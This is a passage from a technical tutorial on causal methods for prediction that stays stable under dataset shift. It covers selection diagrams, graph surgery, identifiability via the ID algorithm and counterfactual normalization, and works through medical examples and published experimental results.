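V = constant + λ₁X₁ + … + λₖXₖ + noise,

where the X's are the direct causes of V and the λ's are the strengths of their effects. An example is a hospital where everyone takes 50 mg more than elsewhere, whether or not they smoke. In a fully linear model, this leaves all the variances and covariances unchanged. A regression from the old hospital would therefore still have the right coefficients, and only its constant could be wrong.

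An *edge-strength shift* changes how strongly one cause affects V. An example is a hospital where doctors give more weight to smoking when they prescribe. Formally, the shift changes the natural direct effect of X on V,

E[V(x′, W(x)) − V(x)],

where W stands for the other direct causes of V. This is the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ while the other causes keep the values they would have had under x.

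Marked arrows can represent all three kinds of shift. For a mean shift, the modeller adds a node for the environment with an unstable arrow into V. A selection node is coarser because it looks the same for all three. A feature set that passes the selection-node test is therefore stable under any of them, but the test can reject a set that would do little harm under a mean shift. Knowing that only one arrow is unstable becomes useful with methods that can remove that arrow's influence and keep the influence of the others.

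### Why the causes of the target are not always the right features

A common rule of thumb is to predict only from the target's direct causes. The rule works if the data include all the direct causes, no unobserved common cause links the target to another variable, and the target's own mechanism is fixed. Under these conditions, taking the direct causes as Z blocks every path from a selection node S to the target T. If the path enters T through a direct cause, that cause is a non-collider in Z and blocks the path. Otherwise the last arrow on the path points out of T. The first arrow points out of S, so the path must contain a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, and the collider nearest T is an effect of T. Because the graph has no loops, neither that collider nor any of its effects can be a cause of T. None of them is therefore in Z, and the path stays blocked.

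However, a feature can be stable without being a cause. In the dementia example from Butler and colleagues, the clinics also measure p-tau217, a biomarker that predicts amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Neurodegeneration, which nobody observes directly, causes the biomarker level, the donepezil prescription and severe dementia. Prescribing policy varies, so the only path from S to the target is

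S → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → severe dementia.

The donepezil prescription is a collider here, and the biomarker is not one of its effects. A model that uses only the biomarker therefore leaves the path closed and is stable, even though the biomarker does not cause dementia. Adding the prescription would open the path, so Butler and colleagues leave it out. The rule of thumb would discard the biomarker as well, which would leave the model with no features.

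The rule can also select an unstable feature. An appendix to *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* analyses a graph that fits the following story. Smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and an unrecorded genetic factor affects both smoking and cancer. Smoking habits vary between populations, so S points at smoking. Tar is the only direct cause of cancer on record, and its own mechanism is fixed. There are two paths to consider:

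- S → smoking → tar → cancer
- S → smoking ← genetic factor → cancer

Using tar closes the chain. But tar is an effect of smoking, which is the collider on the path through the genetic factor, so using tar also opens that path. Among people with the same amount of tar, the share who carry the genetic factor depends on who smokes in that population. Adding smoking leaves the path open, and using neither feature leaves the chain open. This graph therefore has no stable feature set, because the genetic factor, which also causes cancer, is missing from the data.

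Experiments also cast doubt on the rule as a general recipe. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that models using all the features did better than models using only causes, both in the domain they were trained on and in new ones. Adding effects of the target to its causes also improved accuracy in new domains. Discarding every non-cause can therefore lose useful information, though these results don't prove that the added features were stable, because an unstable feature can still help if the shift is moderate.

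### What the modeller must assert and what the data can check

The strongest assumptions in a selection diagram are its missing arrows and S nodes. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, a missing two-headed arrow that two variables share no unobserved cause, and a missing S node that a mechanism never changes. Adding arrows or S nodes can only open more paths, so a feature set that passes the test on one graph also passes on any graph made by removing some of them. A modeller who is unsure whether a mechanism changes can therefore mark it as mutable. But Pearl and Bareinboim note that S nodes at every variable would prevent any transfer between populations, and for prediction a single S node at the target already rules out every feature set.

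Some of these claims are testable, because d-separation implies independences that should appear in the dataset. If the lung cancer records include smoking, we can test whether aspirin and cancer are independent among patients with the same smoking status, and whether smoking and chest pain are independent given cancer and aspirin. The graph implies both, so a clear violation of either would count against it.

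Without smoking, however, there is no independence left to test. Aspirin, cancer and chest pain are all associated with one another, whatever the model conditions on. The same is true of asthma, intensive care and death, and of the prescription, the biomarker and dementia. In all three examples, deciding which features are stable depends on medical knowledge that independence tests on the training data could not refute.

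A single dataset is not enough to determine where the S nodes belong either. A second dataset allows a direct comparison of P(T | Z), but may still not show which mechanism differs. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, a treatment's effect depends on age, but the two studies recorded language proficiency instead of age. Suppose proficiency differs between Los Angeles and New York. The average effect found in Los Angeles holds in New York without adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, but it may not hold if they are older. The recorded data are compatible with both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms stay the same is more demanding than drawing the causal graph of one population.

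One error in the graph can change which feature sets are stable. The dementia graph assumes that donepezil has no effect on whether severe dementia develops within two years. If the drug delays severe symptoms, the graph needs an arrow donepezil → severe dementia, and the path S → donepezil → severe dementia is open when the model uses only the biomarker. Adding the prescription closes that path but opens the one through neurodegeneration, so no stable feature set is left. The biomarker would also become unstable if laboratories measured it differently, because the graph would then need an arrow from S to the biomarker. Butler and colleagues concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but argue that even basic information, such as whether a shift affects the causes of a disease or its symptoms, helps in choosing a strategy.

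## Predicting from a hypothetical intervention

In the lung cancer graph, the only stable feature set is empty, so a model restricted to stable feature sets must predict the same risk for everyone. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues get a more informative prediction from the same graph and data. Their *graph surgery estimator* predicts from the distribution that would hold if someone had set the mutable variables by intervention.

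### The lung cancer calculation

Let T be lung cancer, A aspirin, C chest pain and K smoking, which the records omit. The joint distribution is the product of four mechanisms:

P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K) P(C | T, A).

Only the prescribing policy, P(A | K), differs between hospitals. The intervention do(A) deletes this factor. Summing the rest over smokers and non-smokers gives

P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ_K P(K) P(T | K) P(C | T, A) = P(T) P(C | T, A).

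Dividing by the total over both values of T turns this into a prediction for a patient:

P(T | C, do(A)) = P(T) P(C | T, A) / Σ_T P(T) P(C | T, A).

The modeller can estimate both factors without knowing who smokes. P(T) is the overall cancer rate, and P(C | T, A) is the rate of chest pain among patients with a given cancer status and aspirin use. For each patient, the calculation sets A to the patient's actual aspirin use.

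Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer. The overall cancer rate is then 25%. Among aspirin takers, chest pain affects 50% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. The training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the new hospital does the reverse.

Consider a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin. At the training hospital, 90% of aspirin takers smoke, so 37% of them have cancer, and the patient's risk is

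0.37 × 0.5 / (0.37 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.1) = 0.746.

At the new hospital only 10% of aspirin takers smoke and 13% have cancer, so the risk for the same kind of patient is 0.428. A conventional model trained at the first hospital would still predict 0.746. Surgery uses the overall cancer rate in place of the rate among aspirin takers, and gives the same answer at both hospitals:

0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.625.

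This would be the true risk at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. It is not the true risk at either hospital here, so a stable prediction can still be too high at one hospital and too low at another.

To compare errors over all patients, suppose also that, without aspirin, chest pain affects 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of patients without cancer. The table shows the mean squared error of three predictors. The last column shows the largest error that any prescribing policy could cause.

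| Predictor | Training hospital | New hospital | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model with aspirin and chest pain | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| Graph surgery | 0.149 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| Overall cancer rate only | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Graph surgery is slightly less accurate than the conventional model at the training hospital and clearly more accurate at the new one. It predicts better than the overall cancer rate everywhere, because it also uses chest pain.

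### The general procedure

The method needs a selection diagram and one dataset. It has six steps:

1. Remove the hidden variables from the graph, keeping a record of their effects.
2. List the mutable variables, M.
3. Choose a set Z of other observed variables to condition on.
4. Check whether P(T | Z, do(M)) is identifiable, and if it is, derive a formula for it in terms of the observed data.
5. Fit the terms of the formula and normalise the result, so that the probabilities of the different values of T add up to 1.
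6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every possible Z, and keep the predictor with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

The first step is called *latent projection*. An arrow connects X to Y in the new graph if X affects Y directly or through hidden variables only. Two-headed arrows replace hidden common causes. In the lung cancer graph, for example, lung cancer ↔ aspirin replaces smoking.

Projection can make more variables mutable. If the proportion of smokers also varies between hospitals, a selection node points at smoking. After projection removes smoking from the graph, that node points at both cancer and aspirin, because smoking affects both. A selection node may have only one child, so the modeller splits it in two. Cancer, the target, is then mutable.

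Before the check in step 4, the method simplifies the query by moving a variable from the conditioning set to the intervention whenever observing it and setting it would give the same distribution of T. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, proved that this reduces the problem to one without conditioning, for which a complete test already existed.

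The terms of the formula are ordinary conditional distributions, so the modeller can fit them with any kind of model, including a neural network.

### Testing identifiability

The *ID algorithm* tests whether an interventional distribution is identifiable given a graph. It returns a formula for the distribution if it is and reports failure if it isn't. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a version that removes variables one at a time, an operation called *fixing*.

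Fixing a variable deletes the arrows into it and divides the distribution by the variable's probability given the variables it does not affect. A variable can be fixed unless it directly or indirectly affects another variable that is also connected to it by a path of two-headed arrows. The algorithm sets aside the variables under intervention and groups the remaining relevant variables into *districts*, whose members are linked by two-headed arrows. For each district, it then tries to fix every variable outside it.

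In the lung cancer graph, cancer and chest pain form separate districts once aspirin is removed. For the cancer district, the algorithm fixes chest pain and then aspirin, which leaves P(T). For the chest pain district, it fixes aspirin and then cancer, which leaves P(C | T, A). The product of these two terms is the formula derived above.

The check is quick for any one query because the algorithm never has to try a different order. Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, so it never prevents the algorithm from fixing another one later.

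The calculation can fail if the graph has more hidden causes. Suppose that unrecorded heart disease causes chest pain and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Aspirin then affects chest pain and shares a hidden cause with it, so the algorithm cannot fix aspirin while chest pain is still in the graph. The drug's effect on pain cannot be separated from that of the heart disease using the data. The distribution P(T | do(A)) is identifiable, but it equals the overall cancer rate, so surgery gives the same prediction as the empty feature set.

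When no useful distribution is identifiable, a modeller may settle for a bound. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) defines the task of using source data and a selection diagram to bound quantities such as a classifier's worst-case error in a new environment.

A formula can also be useless in practice if the data lack some combination of values. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) stresses that the ID algorithm's guarantees hold only if certain probabilities are above zero. For example, if no cancer patient in the training data takes aspirin, we can't use that data to estimate how often cancer patients who take aspirin have chest pain.

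### When the target is mutable

No feature set is stable if the target's own mechanism changes, but surgery may still find a stable predictor. It deletes the arrows into the target as well, and predicts only from variables that the target affects. In the lung cancer graph, this leaves

P(C | T, A) / Σ_T P(C | T, A).

This formula leaves out the overall cancer rate, so it treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely before seeing the patient. The patient with chest pain who takes aspirin now gets a prediction of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833.

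Such a prediction can be far from the actual risk. In the earlier example of a disease that was more common in one population than in another, surgery would predict 89% for anyone with the symptom, whereas the true risks were about 30% in the first population and 7% in the second. The output is more useful as a measure of how strongly the symptom indicates the disease, which can be combined with a current estimate of the disease rate to get a proper risk.

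Intervening on the target can help even if its mechanism is fixed. Suppose vaccination policy varies, vaccination lowers the risk of flu, and unrecorded caution makes people both more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to catch flu. The effect of vaccination on flu is then not identifiable. But if vaccination and caution affect fever only through flu, P(fever | flu) is identifiable and stable, and surgery can use it to predict flu. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore try each conditioning set both with and without an intervention on the target.

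### What the method guarantees

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that every predictor it returns is stable. Every distribution it considers involves an intervention on all the mutable variables. The intervention deletes all the arrows out of the selection nodes, so no path connects those nodes to the target.

They also prove that the search is complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. This claim seems to hold only for the kinds of distribution the search covers. Shpitser gives a graph in which P(Y | do(A₁, A₂)) is identifiable but P(Y | do(A₂)) is not. If A₂ is the only mutable variable, intervening on both A₁ and A₂ would still give a stable prediction of Y. The search intervenes on a non-mutable variable such as A₁ only if the simplification before step 4 moves it into the intervention, and in this graph the search appears never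 to try P(Y | do(A₁, A₂)).

Another theorem says that surgery succeeds whenever a stable feature set exists. The proof starts from a stable P(T | Z) and divides the mutable variables into those in Z and those outside it:

- Suppose a mutable variable X in Z had an open path to T that entered X through an arrowhead. X would be a collider between that path and its selection node, so conditioning on X would connect the node to T. Since Z is stable, no such path exists, and observing X is equivalent to setting it.
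- Suppose setting a mutable variable outside Z would change the prediction. Its selection node would then also have an open path to T, which stability again rules out. Setting the variable therefore makes no difference.

P(T | Z) is therefore equal to a distribution in which all the mutable variables are set, and the search includes that distribution.

The converse is false, as the graph with smoking, tar and an unrecorded genetic factor shows. It has no stable feature set, not even the empty one. Let M be smoking, Z tar and T cancer. Surgery gives

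P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σₘ P(T | m, Z) P(m).

This averages the cancer rate at a given level of tar over smokers and non-smokers, weighted by their shares of the training population. Suppose half the population carries the genetic factor, and that 90% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers with heavy tar get cancer. If 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, the cancer rate among people with heavy tar is 82% for smokers and 58% for non-smokers. Half the population smokes, so the average is 70%. If instead 20% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers smoke, the two cancer rates swap and the average is still 70%.

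The modeller can calculate the formula's average only if the training data include some non-smokers with heavy tar, perhaps from other people's smoke.

### Whether surgery has the lowest worst-case risk

A stable predictor doesn't necessarily have the lowest worst-case risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that surgery minimizes worst-case squared error. Both require the distribution conditional on all the non-mutable features to be identifiable. This distribution must also either equal an ordinary conditional distribution P(T | W) for some feature set W, or not depend on the values of the mutable variables.

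The lung cancer graph meets neither condition, but surgery is still optimal with the invented figures above. Surgery does worst when everyone is given aspirin. Taking aspirin then gives no information about smoking, so surgery's predictions are the true risks and no other predictor can have a lower error. The proofs also compare predictors in an environment where the mutable variables do not depend on their usual causes. This comparison proves surgery optimal only if surgery does no worse in the other environments than in this one.

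That seems to fail for the second condition. The tar graph meets this condition, and Subbaswamy and colleagues use the graph as their example of an optimal case. But suppose that with light tar, 50% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer, so surgery predicts 70% for heavy tar and 30% for light tar. In a population where only non-carriers smoke and tar almost always matches smoking, nearly everyone has a 50% chance of cancer, and surgery's mean squared error is about 0.25 + 0.2² = 0.29. Predicting 50% for everyone has an error of 0.25 in every population, so its worst-case risk is lower. One step of the published proof assumes that cancer and tar have the same relationship in each population as they do after the intervention, which is untrue here. The theorem concerns continuous variables, but adding a little noise to these variables would not change the comparison.

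The first condition has independent support from *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which studies graphs without hidden common causes. The paper proves that using all the stable variables is optimal if the target has no direct effect on anything downstream of its mutable effects. It also proves that the surgery distribution reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution exactly when the target has no such effect. If the target does have such an effect, using fewer variables can be better.

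Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and staff choose between two tests. The good test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the useless test is positive half the time for everyone. The choice of test is mutable and may depend on the disease. Surgery predicts a risk of 50% after a positive result on the good test, about 1% after a negative one, and 10% after either result on the useless test. In an environment where all the sick patients get the useless test and all the healthy ones get the good test, surgery has a mean squared error of 0.104. Ignoring the tests and predicting 10% for everyone gives an error of 0.090 in every environment.

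Even the first condition depends on how far the mechanisms can change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies a feature set that leaves out everything downstream of the target's mutable effects. This set is optimal if the possible interventions are strong enough. If the interventions are weak, the omitted variables may change little and still carry useful information about the target.

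Subbaswamy and colleagues also prove that surgery is optimal among stable predictors, but the result applies to loss in the training environment, because their search tries all the conditioning sets and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from that environment. The data contain no direct evidence of which stable predictor would perform worst under another policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on records from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The task was to predict a score for difficulty with everyday activities from brain measurements, demographics and genetic data. They divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The largest mean squared error in any test group was 1.399 for a conventional model, 1.069 for surgery and 0.890 for their own method, which picks the feature set with the lowest error under the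 most harmful shift in the mutable variables. Feature sets with lower validation loss tended to have higher maximum errors. This comparison used a graph learned from several environments, so it is weak evidence of how well either method works with one dataset and an expert's graph.

The search is also slow. With k non-mutable features there are 2ᵏ conditioning sets, and each may need a new model. The Alzheimer's data had 25 such features, which gives more than 33 million sets, and Liu and colleagues estimated that trying them all would take about 6.4 years. Many of the sets give the same prediction, because some of their variables add nothing once the others are known. Grouping these equivalent sets left 25,307 groups, and testing one set from each took 42 hours.

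### Experiments

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested surgery on simulated data from a linear version of the lung cancer graph. They trained it on 1,000 cases from one environment and trained two baselines on 10,000 cases from ten environments. One baseline was ordinary least-squares regression on all the features. The other was causal transfer learning, which compares environments to find a stable feature set. In the main experiment, the effect of smoking on aspirin use varied between environments. They repeated the whole process 500 times, with 100 test environments each time.

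Least squares was the most accurate close to the training environments, but its error rose rapidly further away. Surgery's error stayed low throughout. Causal transfer learning should have chosen the empty feature set, but in 70% of the runs it chose all the features and so behaved like least squares. When the researchers changed the influence of smoking on cancer instead, surgery was again the only consistently stable method. These results show that surgery can work with one training environment if the graph is right. The experiments don't test what happens if the graph is wrong, because the researchers generated the data from the same graph they gave the method.

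The other test used real data, 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme over two years. The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. Nobody knew the true graph, so the researchers proposed one with unrecorded time-related factors as hidden common causes. They assumed that the mechanisms of temperature, wind speed and humidity changed with the season. Under this graph no stable feature set exists, but surgery has an identifiable formula. It averages over temperature much as the tar formula averages over smoking.

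For each year, the models were trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. Surgery and least squares were fit to the pooled data from the three seasons, while anchor regression, another baseline, used the season labels to protect against shifts of limited size. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Test season | Least squares | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
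|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

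Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that it tended to beat least squares in seasons 3 and 4, when least squares had high errors, and they attribute this to surgery's stability. The third season of the second year is a large exception: least squares had its highest error, 47.7, and surgery's was 54.8. Averaged over the eight tests, surgery's error was 34.7, slightly above the 33.9 for least squares, and its highest error was the highest in the table. These results are poor evidence for a method meant to limit the damage from large shifts, although the shifts may have been small or the proposed graph wrong.

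The bicycle test also shows how much the method requires of the modeller. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) acknowledge in *I-SPEC* that the full causal graph is generally unknown. Even with the right graph, surgery can discard useful information, because an intervention on a variable deletes every arrow into it, including those that would have stayed the same.

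## Removing one unstable influence with counterfactual variables

Graph surgery deletes every arrow into a mutable variable. An earlier method, *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), leaves that variable unchanged and subtracts its influence from other features. It replaces a measurement with the value it would have had without some of its causes, and predicts from that value.

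In the paper's example, a hospital wants to screen for meningitis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. As in the lung cancer graph, unrecorded smoking affects both the disease and the use of a drug. The drug here is beta blockers, which also lower blood pressure. Prescribing again varies between hospitals, so only the empty feature set is stable. But if the model were given what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug, it could use the effect of meningitis on blood pressure without relying on the prescribing policy.

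Such a value is a *counterfactual*: the value a variable would have had for the same individual if one of its causes had been different and everything else about the individual had stayed the same. (Counterfactual invariance is a different notion, which concerns how a prediction responds to a nuisance attribute.)

### How the method works

The method assumes that the causes of a variable have separate effects that add up. In the example,

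blood pressure = f(meningitis) + g(beta blockers) + noise.

The training data include diagnoses, so the modeller can estimate f and g. For a new patient, the modeller subtracts g(beta blockers) from the measured blood pressure. This requires the prescription but not the diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

In the graph, the adjustment splits blood pressure into two variables. Meningitis affects the adjusted blood pressure, which together with the beta blockers determines the measured one. The prescribing policy could then affect the prediction only along the path

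adjusted blood pressure → measured blood pressure ← beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis.

Measured blood pressure is a collider on this path and the model does not use it, so the path is closed.

In a larger graph, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with all the recorded features. Remove each one that has an open path to the target through a hidden common cause or through selection into the dataset, checking short paths first.
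2. Go back through the removed features, taking effects before their causes, and restore any whose unstable paths have closed in the meantime.
3. If all of a feature's unstable paths start with its own recorded causes, subtract the effects of those causes and add the adjusted version.
4. Train a model on the resulting features.

Adjustment cannot help if an open unstable path leaves the feature through one of its effects. The influence that the modeller subtracts must also be the same everywhere. In this example, prescribing varies between hospitals, but the drug's effect on blood pressure does not. If another hospital used a stronger drug, subtracting the effect estimated at the training hospital would remove too little.

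### A linear case

The following example adapts one from *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. The target Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and

X = aY + noise,

Z = X + 2Y + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The coefficient a differs between environments. Both X and Z depend on it, so no non-empty feature set is stable. A regression of Z on X and Y in the training data recovers the coefficients 1 and 2, and subtracting the effect of X gives

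Z − X = 2Y + noise.

The unstable coefficient no longer appears. The best prediction from this adjusted variable is 0.4(Z − X). Its error is 0.2Y − 0.4 × noise, so the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 in every environment.

An ordinary regression on X and Z, trained where a = 5, predicts 0.1X + 0.067Z. Its mean squared error in an environment with a given value of a is ((26 − 5a)² + 29)/900.

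| Predictor | a = 5 | a = 3 | a = 0 | a = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted variable Z − X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Regression on X and Z, trained at a = 5 | 0.033 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

The regression is more accurate than the adjusted predictor when a is between about 2.7 and 7.7. At a = −5, X points in the wrong direction, and the regression is less accurate than a predictor that ignores both features.

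Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that all stable predictors have constant error across environments in linear models with normally distributed noise. A stable distribution leaves the same uncertainty about the target for given feature values in every environment, and with normal variables this uncertainty does not depend on those values.

Graph surgery gives the same prediction in this example, because P(Y) P(Z | X, Y) depends on the two features only through Z − X. The linearity assumption becomes useful when surgery's formula is not identifiable.

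### Auxiliary variables

In linear models, an adjusted variable such as Z − X is called an *auxiliary variable*. Chen, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) introduced auxiliary variables in *Incorporating Knowledge into Structural Equation Models using Auxiliary Variables* to help estimate causal effects. If the effect of w on z has a known strength β, the auxiliary variable is z* = z − βw. They proved that the model implies z* is independent of another variable y exactly when z and y are d-separated in the graph without the arrow w → z. Subtracting the effect therefore works like deleting the arrow. β can come from an earlier experiment, expert knowledge or the data.

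This helps in the version of the lung cancer example where unrecorded heart disease affects both aspirin use and chest pain. Surgery could not separate the effect of the drug from that of the disease. Suppose instead that aspirin dose and pain are numerical scores with linear effects, and that random supply shortages change the dose but affect pain in no other way. The shortages are then an *instrument*, and the drug's effect on pain is

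β = covariance(shortage, pain) / covariance(shortage, dose).

Subtracting β × dose from the pain score removes the influence of the prescribing policy and leaves the effects of cancer and heart disease. The surgery method's identifiability test cannot find this solution because it allows the effects to take any form.

*Identification and Model Testing in Linear Structural Equation Models using Auxiliary Variables* (Chen, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2016) warns that adjusting a variable may not be equivalent to deleting an arrow when the analysis also conditions on an effect of that variable. In the linear case, for example, a second noisy reading of Z would still contain the influence of X, so a model that used it alongside Z − X would depend on a again.

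### Experiments

Subbaswamy and Saria first simulated a linear version of the meningitis graph, with 30,000 cases in each environment. The effect of smoking on prescribing was 2 in training and ranged from −3 to 7 across 100 test environments. The error of a regression on blood pressure and beta blockers appeared to grow with the square of the change in this effect from its training value. The error stayed constant for the adjusted model and for a regression that also included smoking.

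They then simulated two hospitals where a chronic condition and its treatment both affected blood pressure. The chronic condition was positively correlated with the target disease at the first hospital and negatively at the second. The treatment wore off exponentially, so its effect was not linear in time. Subbaswamy and colleagues later described the method as requiring linear mechanisms, but this experiment needed only additive ones. The models were trained on 1,600 patients from the first hospital and tested separately on 400 other patients from there and 1,000 from the second.

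| Features | AUC at first hospital | AUC at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Measured values | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The disease shifted blood pressure by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, and that shift alone gives an AUC of about 0.96. The adjustment was therefore almost perfect, as expected, because the researchers fit the same equation that generated the data. Adding the measured values back made the model slightly better at the first hospital and worse at the second.

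To test the effect of poor adjustment, they added random errors to the true counterfactual values. With small errors, the model that used only the adjusted value did better at the second hospital than the one that also used the measured values. With large errors it did worse, because the errors hid the information in blood pressure.

The last test used hospital records of 27,633 patients, of whom 388 had sepsis with a blood-clotting disorder. The adjusted feature was a measure of clotting that depends on sepsis, five types of treatment, seven chronic conditions and age. To create a shift, the researchers discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment a misleading sign of sepsis. They kept a third of the original patients as an unbiased test set and repeated the process 100 times.

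The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare.

| Features | AUC, biased data | AUC, unbiased data | AUPRC, biased data | AUPRC, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured clotting and treatments | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted clotting | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted and measured clotting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

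All three models also used age and the chronic conditions. The adjusted model did worse on the biased data and better on the unbiased data, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had designed the shift to match their graph, so the test shows little about shifts between real hospitals. The selection also raised the rate of sepsis from 1.4% to 2%. Adjusting the clotting measure doesn't correct for this increase, so the model's probabilities could be too high for the original population even if the model ranks patients well.

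### Three levels of stable distribution

In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable distributions in three levels: conditional, interventional and counterfactual. Stable feature sets belong to the first level and graph surgery to the second. Each level can remove unstable influences more precisely than the one before it.

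The linear case shows the difference if a hidden common cause also links X and Y in a stable way. Suppose this common cause gives the noise in X a correlation of 0.6 with Y. The only unstable arrow is still Y → X.

| Level | Stable distribution | What it deletes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(Y) | X and Z, with all their arrows | 1 |
| Interventional | P(Y given Z, do(X)) | Both Y → X and X ↔ Y | 0.2 |
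| Counterfactual | P(Y given X(Y = 0), Z(X = x)) | Only Y → X | 0.18 |

Here X(Y = 0) is the value X would have had if Y had been 0, and Z(X = x) is the value of Z with X held at its observed value x. The third level keeps the information from the hidden common cause that surgery discards.

The levels are nested. Every stable conditional distribution equals some surgery distribution. Every interventional distribution is a counterfactual one in which the variable is set to the same value in every equation, so P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y(X = x). Counterfactuals can do more because they allow a variable to take different values in different equations. If no stable distribution exists at the third level, none exists at the first two. However, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a complete search procedure for the third level as an open problem.

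The most precise distribution may also be useless for prediction. Calculating X(Y = 0) = X − aY requires the new environment's value of a and also Y, which the model is supposed to predict. Counterfactual normalization avoids this problem by subtracting only the stable effects of recorded causes other than the target.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also propose using the third level to replace an unstable mechanism instead of removing it. The modeller chooses a hypothetical policy and reweights the training cases as if that policy had produced them. The resulting model uses ordinary measured features. With a suitable policy, it has the lowest possible worst-case risk for a bounded loss. But stability alone does not identify a good policy. Choosing the training hospital's own policy also gives a distribution that does not depend on where the data came from, and using that distribution gives the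 conventional model.

They compared the levels on 278,947 emergency department visits, simulating changes in how often doctors ordered a lactate test for patients with sepsis. The third-level model had the lowest worst-case squared error, but only slightly lower than surgery's. When they measured error with logarithmic loss instead, the third-level model did worse than surgery.

### The price of the third level

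A modeller can always estimate a conditional distribution from enough data. They can estimate an interventional distribution only if it is identifiable from the graph, and estimating a counterfactual usually also requires assumptions about the form of the equations.

Chest pain in the lung cancer example is either present or absent, so there is no score from which to subtract the effect of aspirin. Among patients with cancer, 80% had pain without aspirin and 50% had pain with it. The probability that a cancer patient who takes aspirin and has no pain would have had pain without the drug is 60% if aspirin never causes pain, but could be as high as 100% if it sometimes does. A randomised trial could confirm the two pain rates but could not determine this probability. Surgery does not need it because it uses only the rates.

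De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives an example with a numerical outcome. A patient, Alice, received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. The average score is 7.8 at that dose and 9.7 at a dose of 6. In one model, a patient's deviation from the average is the same at both doses, so Alice would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose. In another, the deviation changes sign, so she would have scored 12.6. Both models predict the same results for every experiment. Assuming additive noise selects the first model, but no experiment can show that this choice is right.

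Prediction requires less than knowing what would have happened to Alice. In both of De Lara's models, subtracting the average for the dose leaves a deviation with the same distribution at every dose. Similarly, in the meningitis graph, it is enough that the adjusted blood pressure is independent of beta blockers among patients with the disease and among those without it. We can test this independence on the training data. If the drug has a weaker effect in patients with meningitis, for example, the test should fail because the effects of the drug and the disease are not additive.

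Additive noise does not remove the need for a graph either. In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider models with additive, independent noise and no hidden variables. Under some technical conditions, the data distribution and the graph together determine each individual's counterfactual, but different graphs can fit the same distribution and give different counterfactuals. For example, if two normally distributed variables have a linear relationship, the arrow between them could point either way. Removing the influence of the first variable changes the second only if the arrow points from the first to the second.

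Stronger assumptions can replace some of this knowledge. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, assume that the target is a function of its causes plus additive noise. In their model, the causal predictor has the same expected squared error whether its prediction is high or low. They reweight a single dataset to create artificial environments and look for a predictor with this property. The method identifies the causal predictor only under a further orthogonality condition.

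## Working with a partly known graph

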